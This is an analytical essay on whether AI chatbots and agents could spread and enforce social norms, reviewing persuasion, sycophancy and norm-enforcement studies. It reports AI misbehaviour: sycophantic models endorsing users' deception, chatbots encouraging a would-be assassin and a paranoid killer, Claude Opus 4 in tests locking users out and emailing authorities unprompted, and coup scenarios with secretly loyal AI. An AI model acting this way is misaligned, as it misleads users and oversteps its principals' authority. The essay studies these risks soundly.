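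The conversations also affected belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. This is the closest these experiments come to changing a worldview rather than a single opinion, though Costello and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Political leanings did not reliably affect how much people changed their minds. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but people who used it often changed them less.

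The participants' false beliefs were easy to undo. When a second conversation corrected the claims made by GPT-4o without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from a source the participants had just found persuasive. It would probably be harder to correct people who had held a belief for years among neighbours who shared it.

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When a model argued against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. Participants had become more convinced but were reluctant to say so in public,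 and a belief that people keep to themselves won't help them coordinate punishment.

Conversations with AI can also lead people to sign petitions, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), but signing a petition is much easier than confronting somebody.

### Asking a machine who was in the wrong

Hadfield and Weingast's elders only have to make rulings that others will follow, and they don't need to persuade the village of anything. There is some evidence that people let language models fill this role.

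In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had produced arguments for both answers on different occasions. Participants' judgements tended to follow whichever advice they saw, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most thought they would have judged the same way without it. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy.

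However, people don't accept everything they are told. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a study in which, according to its title, people defer to AI moral advice, "but not blindly". It is also easier to follow advice about a stranger's dilemma than to accept a ruling against oneself, as the miller would have to do.

Regular use may make people more willing to consult AI systems. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked to an AI system every day for four weeks. Among those assigned to talk about personal matters, the share who would choose an AI for such conversations rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. Those who talked about impersonal subjects did not become more likely to choose an AI. The researchers asked about sharing personal matters,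 not about right and wrong, but the personal matters people share include quarrels with friends and relatives.

Some people also use AI systems to settle arguments in public. On the social network X, users tag xAI's chatbot Grok beneath a disputed post and ask whether it is true, and everyone reading the thread can see the reply. Researchers have studied this practice in settings including the 2025 Portuguese elections.

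Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that organisations can give a machine's judgement authority it wouldn't have earned from individuals, by delegating decisions to it and writing rules around its output. A clerk may follow a fraud score because her manager requires it, whatever she thinks of the software, but then she is deferring to her employer's authority rather than the software's.

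### Deferring to a prediction

People may also adjust their behaviour to what they think an AI system knows about them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory.

1. Box A always contains one dollar. Box B contains either three dollars or nothing.
2. The participant may take both boxes or only Box B.
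3. An AI system has supposedly predicted the choice already. If it predicted that the participant would take only Box B, that box contains three dollars. Otherwise it is empty.
4. The participant chooses without knowing the prediction. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

Since the contents are fixed, taking both boxes always pays a dollar more. But someone who believes the AI can foresee her choice may reason that if she takes only Box B, the AI will have predicted this and filled the box.

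In the larger of the first two studies, with 601 people, between 42% and 45% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they thought a random process had filled the box. There was no real prediction, and the supposed AI made no recommendations or threats. In a later study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results. In one group, the supposed AI predicted every time that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty, but 31% still took only Box B in the last round.

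Belief in an AI system's forecasts might restrain people much as, in Max Weber's account, belief in predestination restrained Calvinists. They thought God had already decided whom to save, and Weber argued that they lived strict lives partly to reassure themselves that they were among the saved. If people came to believe that an AI system could foresee who would cheat, and that lenders or employers acted on its forecasts, some might avoid cheating even when nobody was watching, partly to reassure themselves that they were not among the likely cheaters.

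But Naito and Shirado studied predictions about a dollar rather than judgements of right and wrong. The effect was also not unique to AI. In a study with written scenarios, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, compared with 27% when an AI had made it and 11% when there was no prediction.

### Exaggerating how harshly people react

People need some idea of how others will react before they decide whether to break a norm or scold someone else for breaking one. If they ask a language model, they may get an exaggerated answer.

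For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 short descriptions of people breaking everyday norms, such as borrowing a relative's underwear. They asked 871 people in the United States how various observers would and should react. Respondents expected much more restraint from strangers than from friends and relatives.

| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the offender |
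| --- | --- | --- |
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The expected rate of confrontation by strangers is plausible because it is close to the rate in the field experiments on littering. When Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six language models, all six predicted punishment too often where people expected none. The smaller, freely available models overestimated acquaintances' gossip by up to 66%. When asked how observers *should* react, the models favoured gossip less and open confrontation more, while the human raters still preferred restraint.

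Rai and colleagues suggest that widespread use of such models could create a new form of pluralistic ignorance, in which people think their communities are more punitive than they are. The men in Riyadh misjudged their neighbours in a similar way, and the mistake affected how they treated their wives.

The model of false enforcement by Centola and colleagues shows how a chatbot's mistake about which norms people enforce could become true. Take a man who privately rejects a norm with a conviction of 0.2. If one of his eight neighbours presses people to obey, he ignores the pressure because it is only 0.125. Suppose a chatbot wrongly convinces him that three neighbours would object, and he acts on that belief. He now perceives a pressure of 0.375, so he obeys. Because this exceeds his conviction by more than 0.125, the margin the model requires for enforcement, he also puts real pressure on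 his neighbours to obey.

An exaggerated forecast could also discourage enforcement, because someone who expects others to confront an offender may leave it to them. This is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Rai and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's expectations, but they covered only American norms and did not test how reading the answers affects users. If the human raters were exaggerating, as people often do, the models' answers would be even less accurate.

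### Whether views become more alike

An AI model that persuades people makes their views more alike only if it draws them towards the same position. Suppose one person starts at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and another at 80. If the model moves both up by 10 points, they are still 60 points apart. If it moves each a fifth of the way towards 60, they end up at 28 and 76, and the gap shrinks to 48. The average shifts reported in most persuasion experiments don't show which of these is happening.

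AI systems may lead people's views to converge, partly because models tend to give everyone similar answers. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers narrow the range of ideas a model expresses when they train it by rewarding answers that people find helpful and harmless. Journalists, officials and ordinary users who rely on the same few models may then adopt the same framing of an issue without noticing.

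*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) gives direct evidence that an AI writing assistant can influence its users' opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their own opinions were closer to it. If everybody used the same assistant, this effect would tend to make their views more alike.

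However, different models can promote different worldviews. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe political figures. The models' evaluations varied with the language of the question and with who had built the model. This would favour a separate worldview for each country or bloc over a single worldview for everyone, although a worldview shared within a country would be enough for enforcing norms there.

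### What governments require of models

China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power. A Chinese user who asks several domestic chatbots about a political case should therefore get answers within the same limits.

States can also influence models they don't regulate. Waight and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state media material in publicly available training data. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. That could reflect other differences between texts in the two languages, so the researchers gave an open model extra training on state propaganda. Its answers became more favourable, which suggests that the propaganda itself has an effect.

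In July 2025 President Trump used the US government's power as a customer, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. His order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour. It doesn't restrict what companies offer the public, so a company could sell the government one version and everyone else another. But maintaining two versions takes work, and some companies may prefer to adjust the model they offer everyone.

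A government that shaped AI models' answers would still be a kind of central authority. But like the elders in Hadfield and Weingast's model, it would need no app for informers and no police to enforce the verdicts, as long as people trusted the answers and acted on them.

Companies can also change a chatbot's behaviour suddenly, sometimes without meaning to. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Villagers would soon stop planning around their elders' rulings if those rulings changed this unpredictably.

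### Flattery

The main reason to doubt that AI systems could coordinate punishers is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter whoever is using them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues trace sycophancy to training methods that reward whatever satisfies users, who usually prefer agreement to correction.

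In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

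Rathje and colleagues (2025) found much the same with political opinions. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased.

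Now suppose the bakers and the miller all consult the same sycophantic chatbot instead of the elders, and it gives each of them a different verdict. When Anna says that late flour ruined her morning's trade, the chatbot tells her that the miller wronged her. When the miller says that a wheel broke and he delivered as soon as he could, it tells him that he behaved reasonably. When Ben says that he has never minded waiting, it tells him that the matter is hardly worth a boycott.

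This could be worse than having no interpreter. Because the chatbot seems unbiased, Anna expects Ben to have reached the same conclusion. When he keeps buying flour, she takes it as bad faith and may give up on joint boycotts. With the travelling preacher, she could at least have known that Ben was following somebody else.

### Private answers and common knowledge

Even if a chatbot gave everyone the same verdict, punishers would still lack the common knowledge they need of what counts as an offence, because nobody sees what the chatbot tells other people in private. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast chatbots with newspapers, whose mistakes rivals can challenge in front of the same readers.

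Hadfield's later work makes the requirement explicit for societies that include AI agents. An essay she co-wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a group needs a single classification scheme, even though its members may belong to families, churches and workplaces with their own schemes. Something also has to settle which scheme applies where. Millions of personal assistants that remember their users' opinions would have no such arrangement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which a model that had inferred a user's politics kept adjusting its wording on unrelated topics.

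This is a serious objection, but it depends on how people use AI systems and how companies design them. People don't have to see one another's answers if they know that the answers are the same. Two strangers can each add up a bill on their own calculators and expect to agree. If models gave the same verdict whoever asked, and everyone knew it, a private answer could serve many of the purposes of a public ruling. Companies have some incentive to provide such consistency for tax rules or medical doses. They have less incentive in a quarrel between neighbours, where each user would rather hear that he is right.

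Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also think convergence and flattery could coexist. A model could give similar, moderate answers to most people while agreeing with those who already hold strong views. This would bring the indifferent majority's views closer together without reconciling committed opponents. They find it hard to predict which tendency will dominate, because the outcome depends on how far companies personalise their products, how firmly people hold their opinions and what sells.

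AI systems can also answer in public, as when Grok replies in a thread on X and each reader knows that the others can see the reply. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a language model read the opinions of people in small groups and draft statements that the whole group might endorse. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators more often than not, and their views moved closer together. Everyone in a group read the same statement, so they all knew what the model had told the others. But the researchers had brought these people together to consider one text. Outside such a setting, anyone who dislikes a chatbot's verdict can privately ask another.

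## From accepting an AI system's view to enforcing it

Suppose two neighbours ask a chatbot about a third, get the same verdict and believe it. The third neighbour is no worse off until one of them stops greeting him, complains to his landlord or tells him what she thinks.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko study political violence, where few of the people who hold a view act on it. They model opinion and action as two separate pyramids. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are people who sympathise with it, then people who approve of violence for it, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through those who campaign legally and those who break the law, to those who kill.

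Someone can be high on the opinion pyramid and low on the action pyramid, or the reverse. In McCauley and Moskalenko's account, the great majority of people who approve of violence never commit any. Some people join a violent group because a friend belongs to it or because they want excitement, and adopt its beliefs only afterwards.

A similar gap exists between disapproval and ordinary sanctions. The Athens passengers disapproved of littering but said nothing. If a chatbot tells Anna that the miller has wronged Ben, it gives her an opinion about the miller, but she still has to decide that it is her business to act, and then act.

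Some people take both steps without orders from any organisation. In 1878 Vera Zasulich shot and wounded the governor of St Petersburg, who had ordered the flogging of a political prisoner she had never met. The shooting was an extreme form of third-party punishment. A jury acquitted her. McCauley and Moskalenko use her as an example of people who feel the suffering of others so strongly that they think they must act. They also describe a second type of lone attacker, who is isolated, has a grievance and is often depressed. Both descriptions fit many people who never hurt anybody, so neither would help much to identify attackers in advance.

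*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone attackers and found that most had told family or friends something of what they intended. A friend may be alarmed and try to talk the person out of it. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says could take the friend's place as a listener without trying to dissuade the person.

Attackers of this kind are very rare, but a self-policing society depends on huge numbers of small penalties, so experiments on what ordinary people will do after talking to an AI system are more useful here than research on killers.

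### What a conversation can get people to do

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, an AI model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

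The researchers varied the models and their instructions, and found that how many minds a version changed was practically unrelated to how many signatures it collected. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act got more signatures (21.2 points), and a mixture of all the strategies got the most (23.7 points).

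In an exploratory analysis, the model changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from people who already supported it. This fits McCauley and Moskalenko's two pyramids. An AI system that spread a worldview by supplying facts might persuade many people but lead few of them to enforce it. It could find enforcers more easily among people who already agreed with it but had never acted on that view.

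*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could get people to give away money, and compared it with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant exchanged text messages with a canvasser or the model for about ten minutes, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the model gave about 21p more.

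Only 6 percentage points more people donated after talking to the model than after talking to the canvassers. The average donor gave about 13p more with the model, so much of its advantage came from larger gifts. The canvassers had to type, and might have done better in person.

The effect didn't last. When the researchers gave the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers made a detectable difference. In the project's other experiments, the model's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

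The table adds two acts on which AI had less effect. The last row comes from Costello and colleagues' experiment with conspiracy theories.

| Act | What it required | Effect of the AI conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing a petition | A name and an email address | 12.8 to 19.7 points more people signed |
| Donating | Part of a £1 bonus | About 21p more per person |
| Clicking a screen to raise money for a campaign | Up to 100 clicks | 2.3 more clicks, and no clear effect without one of the eight petitions |
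| Posting in support of a conspiracy theory | Stating the belief to others | About 9 points more people were willing, which could be chance |

Sanctioning a neighbour differs from all of these because it starts a quarrel with someone the sanctioner will meet again, whereas donating to Save the Children hurts nobody and hardly anyone will resent it. The donors also decided within minutes of the conversation, and they gave away money the researchers had just handed them. A neighbour may offend months after a chatbot has explained why the offence matters, when most of the conversation's effect has worn off.

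Two things narrow the gap between accepting an AI system's view and enforcing it. People can consult a chatbot on the evening of a quarrel, so the advice may be fresh when they decide what to do. Many sanctions also take very little effort. Refusing a favour or leaving someone off a guest list is closer to signing a petition than to confronting a stranger in a station. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes nearest to measuring whether people act on a model's view. People who discussed a real conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they were parties to the conflict, and the researchers recorded what they intended rather than what they did.

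### People whom chatbots encouraged

On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old named Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle armed and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre by British troops at Amritsar. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he talked about his plan. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

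Chail seems to have had the idea before he started using the chatbot. According to the prosecution, he had already applied for jobs in the police and armed forces to get close to the royal family. The court also heard that he had become psychotic. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but we can't know from the case whether he would have acted without it.

In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed that people were plotting against him and supported his suspicion that his mother was involved. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot had deepened his delusions. The complaint gives only the estate's account.

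We would expect to see some cases like these even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Suppose 500 million people use chatbots, and one in ten million of them would attack somebody in a given year whatever a chatbot said. Investigators would then find chatbot conversations on the devices of 50 attackers a year, and some would seem to encourage the attack. Courts also never hear about people whom a chatbot talked out of violence. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots, or who used more and less agreeable ones.

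These cases are also poor models for a shared order. The man in Connecticut was suspicious of his own family, so no neighbour could have adopted his suspicion as a norm. Many people share Chail's anger about Amritsar, but hardly any would have accepted his conclusion.

Some chatbot users have formed groups. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described people who had spent long hours with chatbots, most often GPT-4o. The chatbots took on names and personalities and began to talk about spirals, recursion and awakening. Users posted this material in online groups and exchanged texts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. Some campaigned for the rights of AI systems.

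If Lopez is right, separate private conversations gave these people a shared vocabulary that nobody had written for them. That would be some evidence against the expectation that flattering chatbots will lead every user in a different direction. But she collected her examples from public posts, so she couldn't tell how common such users were. She also described them recruiting and publishing rather than punishing anyone.

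Users also put pressure on OpenAI when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. So many complained that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. These users had lost something they were fond of, so they were acting more like victims than like third parties.

### Handing the work to an AI agent

A person who won't confront a neighbour might let an AI agent do it. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal, so it can act as well as answer questions. A tenant could have one read her building's message group, find that somebody is subletting against the rules, and send the landlord a complaint. She would need almost no time and no courage, and she would hardly need to feel strongly about subletting. If the complaint is anonymous, the neighbour won't know whom to blame.

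People may also let a machine do things they would hesitate to do themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Participants cheated far more when they could hand the reporting to a machine and give it only a vague goal. It is unclear whether people would be as ready to let a machine inform on a neighbour.

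Some models report wrongdoing without being asked. In tests that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model found evidence that its user was doing something seriously wrong. If it had access to a computer and an instruction such as "take initiative", it often locked the user out or emailed journalists and the authorities.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that models from different developers varied widely in how often they reported wrongdoing. They reported it more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complex or they had a detailed procedure to follow. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) cites other tests in which agents reported wrongdoing, but notes that Anthropic's models mostly refused a mix of tasks that included surveillance. A model might therefore report its user's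 fraud without being asked, yet refuse that user's request to spy on neighbors.

These tests mostly involve serious wrongdoing, so they are weak evidence of how agents would respond to subletting or an offensive joke. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) simulated milder unfairness by having agents built on GPT-4o play a game that researchers had earlier run with people.

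1. An agent watches a player who has 10 dollars and shares none of it.
2. The agent can pay 2 dollars to take 6 from that player.
3. Another player then decides how much money to entrust to the agent. In the public version, this player knows whether the agent punished. In the private version, the player doesn't know, and the agent is aware of this.

The share of agents that punished fell from 64.8% in public to 48.9% in private, a drop of about a quarter. Cross and colleagues take this drop as an estimate of how much people punish for the sake of their reputation, but they had not yet tested the prediction on people. GPT-4o's training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment.

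A result from an early version of the simulation matters more for delegation. Every agent punished the selfish player until Cross and colleagues gave the agents individual backgrounds and traits, after which some let the player off. Whoever configures an agent can therefore greatly affect how punitive it is, perhaps without meaning to.

### Whose norms agents follow

An agent that reports offences must be able to recognise them. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested what makes agents comply with a rule themselves in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. Twelve language models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended a printer toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged 2,800 dollars, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged 5,200.

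Ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier when the instructions said that a state regulation required one. When the instructions said only that the state had passed a regulation on such purchases and that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of it, the models chose a certified supplier 69% of the time on average. They did so 94% of the time with a note that local community groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers.

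Community pressure thus seems to have worked better than a government rule, but that rule didn't clearly demand anything. Okamoto and colleagues also describe the set-up inconsistently, saying in one place that the note about community groups replaced the regulation and in another that the regulation always followed it. If the second description is correct, the 94% reflects both influences, and the experiment can't show which is stronger.

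The models were easy to sway in other ways. Mentioning a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed reduced compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 100% to 34%, even when the rule was a clear command. The model seems to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. When the rule was vague, the fine was small and an employee said the order was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Agents like these would be unreliable at enforcing a norm, since an offender could often get past them by saying he was in a hurry.

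Agents can also influence one another. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of the naming game that Centola and his colleagues had run with people, where a committed minority of about a quarter could overturn a convention. In the new version, paired AI agents each chose a word, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last three encounters. The researchers worked out what share of the population would have to insist on a different word before the rest switched to it.

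The share of committed agents needed to replace one word with another depended heavily on which words were competing. Among agents running a DeepSeek model, 3% were enough for one change, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some words were replaced without any committed agents, while others survived a committed minority of any size. Flint and colleagues also found that a minority too small to replace a word directly could sometimes succeed by first moving everyone to a third word. However, fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word required less total commitment than a direct change.

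If agents worked out what to report by copying other agents, a company that controlled a few per cent of them might or might not be able to change what all of them treated as an offence, and nobody could tell without testing that particular change. In the experiment, no word was better than any other, the agents all ran on the same model, and none could punish another. But people would resist some changes to what counts as an offence much more than a change of word, and their agents might too.

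### What cheaper punishment changes

People punish others more when it costs them less. Anderson and Putterman (2006) found this in *Do Non-Strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* by varying what players had to pay to take a dollar from someone else.

Axelrod's norms game illustrates how this could affect the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose that reporting agents make each bystander five times as likely to notice an offence, and that a bystander who punishes loses 0.1 points instead of 2. An offender still gains 3 points from the offence and loses 9 each time someone punishes him.

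| | Without agents | With agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a given bystander notices | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of punishing once | 2 | 0.1 |
| Average loss per offence to someone who always punishes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty an offender can expect from each such person | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Such people needed to deter him | 4 | 1 |

People who never punish still do better than those who do, but by a quarter as much. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a slight tendency to copy the majority can make up for the punishers' disadvantage, and the smaller the disadvantage, the weaker that tendency can be.

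In the last row of the table, which matters most, four of the 19 bystanders have to be committed punishers without agents, but only one has to be with them. A norm could then hold even if 18 of the 19 don't care about it, because the other one has set her agent to report every breach. Someone who opposes the norm could enforce the opposite one in the same way. If one tenant's agent reports people who fly a flag and another's reports people who don't, everybody in the building violates one of the two norms.

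The default setting could matter even more than the price. People usually leave punishment to others by doing nothing. If agents reported offences unless their owners told them not to, owners who did nothing would be taking part in punishment, and opting out would take effort. A worldview's norms could then be enforced with few active believers, as long as most owners didn't object strongly enough to change the setting. But the company that chose the default would be deciding what millions of agents punished, which is close to what a central authority does.

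This arithmetic assumes that every report hurts the offender as much as a punishment used to. A complaint does nothing unless a landlord, an employer or a crowd acts on it, and they may give little weight to reports that take little effort to file. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 messages, of which ten break a norm. If it catches nine of these and wrongly flags one in 200 of the rest, it will file about 59 reports, about 50 of them mistaken. A landlord who receives them will either check them all, which uses up the time the tenants saved, or start to ignore them.

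He could also hand the checking to another agent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes what this might lead to in a hypothetical welfare system. One office's agent gives an applicant a high risk score for fraud, partly because of where he lives. Agents at other offices receive the score without the reasons behind it, treat it as a fact about him, and check him more strictly or serve him more slowly.

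Darius and colleagues base the scenario on SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud detection system that a court halted in 2020. They don't claim the scenario will come true, but if it did, the applicant would suffer much as an outcast does, even though no official had ordered it and none of his neighbours had anything against him.

Making punishment easy would also take away one of the rewards for punishing, which is other people's trust. In the human experiment that Cross and colleagues imitated, players entrusted 62% of their money to someone who had paid to punish a selfish player, and 45% to someone who hadn't. The punishers did give back a larger share. A tenant whose agent automatically reports people gives up almost nothing, so the reports tell her neighbours little about her character. If every other agent in the building reports too, the neighbours may learn more from the one tenant who has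 switched hers off, and may suspect that she is hiding something.

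## Whether an AI-supplied self-policing order could form and last

A tenant whose neighbours' AI agents report her every lapse can still move to another building. AI-supplied norms could ruin a society's future only if they applied wherever she moved and lasted beyond her lifetime. Suppose most people's AI assistants adopt the norm that anyone who has ever committed fraud should never work again, and that whoever hires such a person shares the guilt. This norm would become a lasting catastrophe only if five conditions held.

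- Most people judge right and wrong by the same framework.
- The framework is harsh or mistaken.
- People act on it against others.
- Objecting to it becomes so costly that hardly anyone does.
- The framework stops changing.

Nobody has good estimates of how likely each of these five conditions is to hold, and modest disagreements about each one compound. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. With an 80% chance for each, it would be about 33%.

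### Other ways a bad order could become permanent

Researchers have paid more attention to scenarios in which someone or something other than the public enforces the norms. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes how stable totalitarianism might last for centuries or longer. A totalitarian state uses an imposed ideology alongside violence, surveillance and intrusive policing. War, revolt and succession problems have brought down such regimes. Advanced AI might help a dictator with all three, including succession, because an AI system could keep pursuing his goals after his death. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the risk at below 1% over about the next century, but considers this estimate very uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

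In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems replace the people who could have stopped a ruler by refusing to cooperate. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay, summarises a report by Davidson and others on how such a coup might happen. Developers might build AI systems with secret loyalties to particular people, or a small group might gain sole access to the most capable systems. The plotters could be fanatics or merely ambitious, and they wouldn't need the public to believe anything.

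*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that nobody has to plan, in which AI systems slowly take over the work people do in the economy, culture and government, and all three drift away from what people want. Ideologies have always depended on people to hold and spread them, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without people, an ideology could do far more damage and still survive.

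| Route | Part that ideology plays | Who enforces | What might end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable totalitarianism | The state imposes it to keep control | Officials, with surveillance technology | War, revolt, a failed succession |
| AI-enabled coup | Optional | Machines that a few people control | Rival forces, or AI systems that refuse to help |
| Gradual disempowerment | It spreads even if it harms people | Nobody in particular | Nobody has a concrete plan |
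| AI-supplied self-policing | People judge and punish by it | Ordinary people and their AI agents | Schism, expense, sudden collapse |

A self-policing order has no leader whose death could bring it down. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, largely because they feared a girl with natural feet would not find a good husband. Seventeenth-century emperors tried to ban the practice and failed, but most families gave it up within a few decades around 1900. A norm that ordinary people enforce can therefore outlast dynasties, though it can also end much faster than it began.

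The routes could also combine. A dictator who controlled a popular chatbot might use it to get neighbours to do work that would otherwise require police or drones.

### Whether one framework could reach most people

Because AI models flatter their users and differ between countries, they are unlikely to give everyone a single worldview. But a harsh norm needs to reach only the people its target depends on, such as employers, landlords and relatives. Suppose a former fraudster applies to 20 firms, each with a 5% chance of ignoring the norm against hiring him. If the firms decide independently, he has a 64% chance of finding at least one that will take him. If all 20 follow the same model's recommendation, his chance is 5%.

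Competition between AI companies on price and speed would not help him unless their models also reached different moral verdicts about him. A rule requiring employers to make such decisions themselves, or to use a variety of models, would restore some of his chances.

AI could also split a society into closed communities. Parents who want to keep their children away from outside ideas currently have to vet books, find sympathetic teachers and accept that the children may struggle to earn a living elsewhere. AI systems could write thousands of novels that fit the community's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends. If AI did most paid work, members would also have less need for outside qualifications and contacts.

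Better information might not open such communities up. A devout man whose assistant told him that his faith was unfounded might well replace the assistant rather than give up his faith, and he could choose a new model that helped him shield his children from doubt.

Isolation on this scale would prevent a single worldview from spreading to everyone, but each community could still develop a harsh order of its own. Its members would also find it harder to see that people elsewhere live better, so harmful norms would face less competition. A right to leave would help adults who know what life is like outside, but it would do little for a child whose tutor, books and friends all come from inside the community, unless the law also guaranteed her some contact with outsiders.

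### Whether the framework would be harsh or mistaken

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst ideologies share three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into the good and the irredeemably evil, and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. The essay covers 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million deaths, 68% of the total, and it considers fanaticism a major cause of eight of them. The exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, where it was rivalry between states.

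The essay acknowledges that its count depends on many judgements. For example, it splits the Second World War into three entries. If these were combined, fanaticism would be a major cause of six of the remaining eight atrocities, and two others would have to be added to bring the list back to ten. Some readers objected that counting only intentional killing favours the conclusion, because it leaves out accidental famines and epidemics. The reply was that people also kill intentionally for land, money or power, so the result could have been different.

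A commenter blamed mass killing on imbalances of power and thought that often just as many people would have been killed without ideology. His example was the Mongols, who killed on a vast scale to build an empire but tolerated many religions. The reply in the essay's defence was that preventing eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would still be worth a great deal, and that there were relatively few wars between states while one country was dominant after the Cold War. The commenter answered that it is safer to spread power out, because a benevolent power may not stay benevolent.

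In a self-policing order, the power to punish is already spread across the population, but the power to define offences may be concentrated if most people consult the same few models. Spreading that power too would answer the commenter's worry, but people would then agree less about what to punish.

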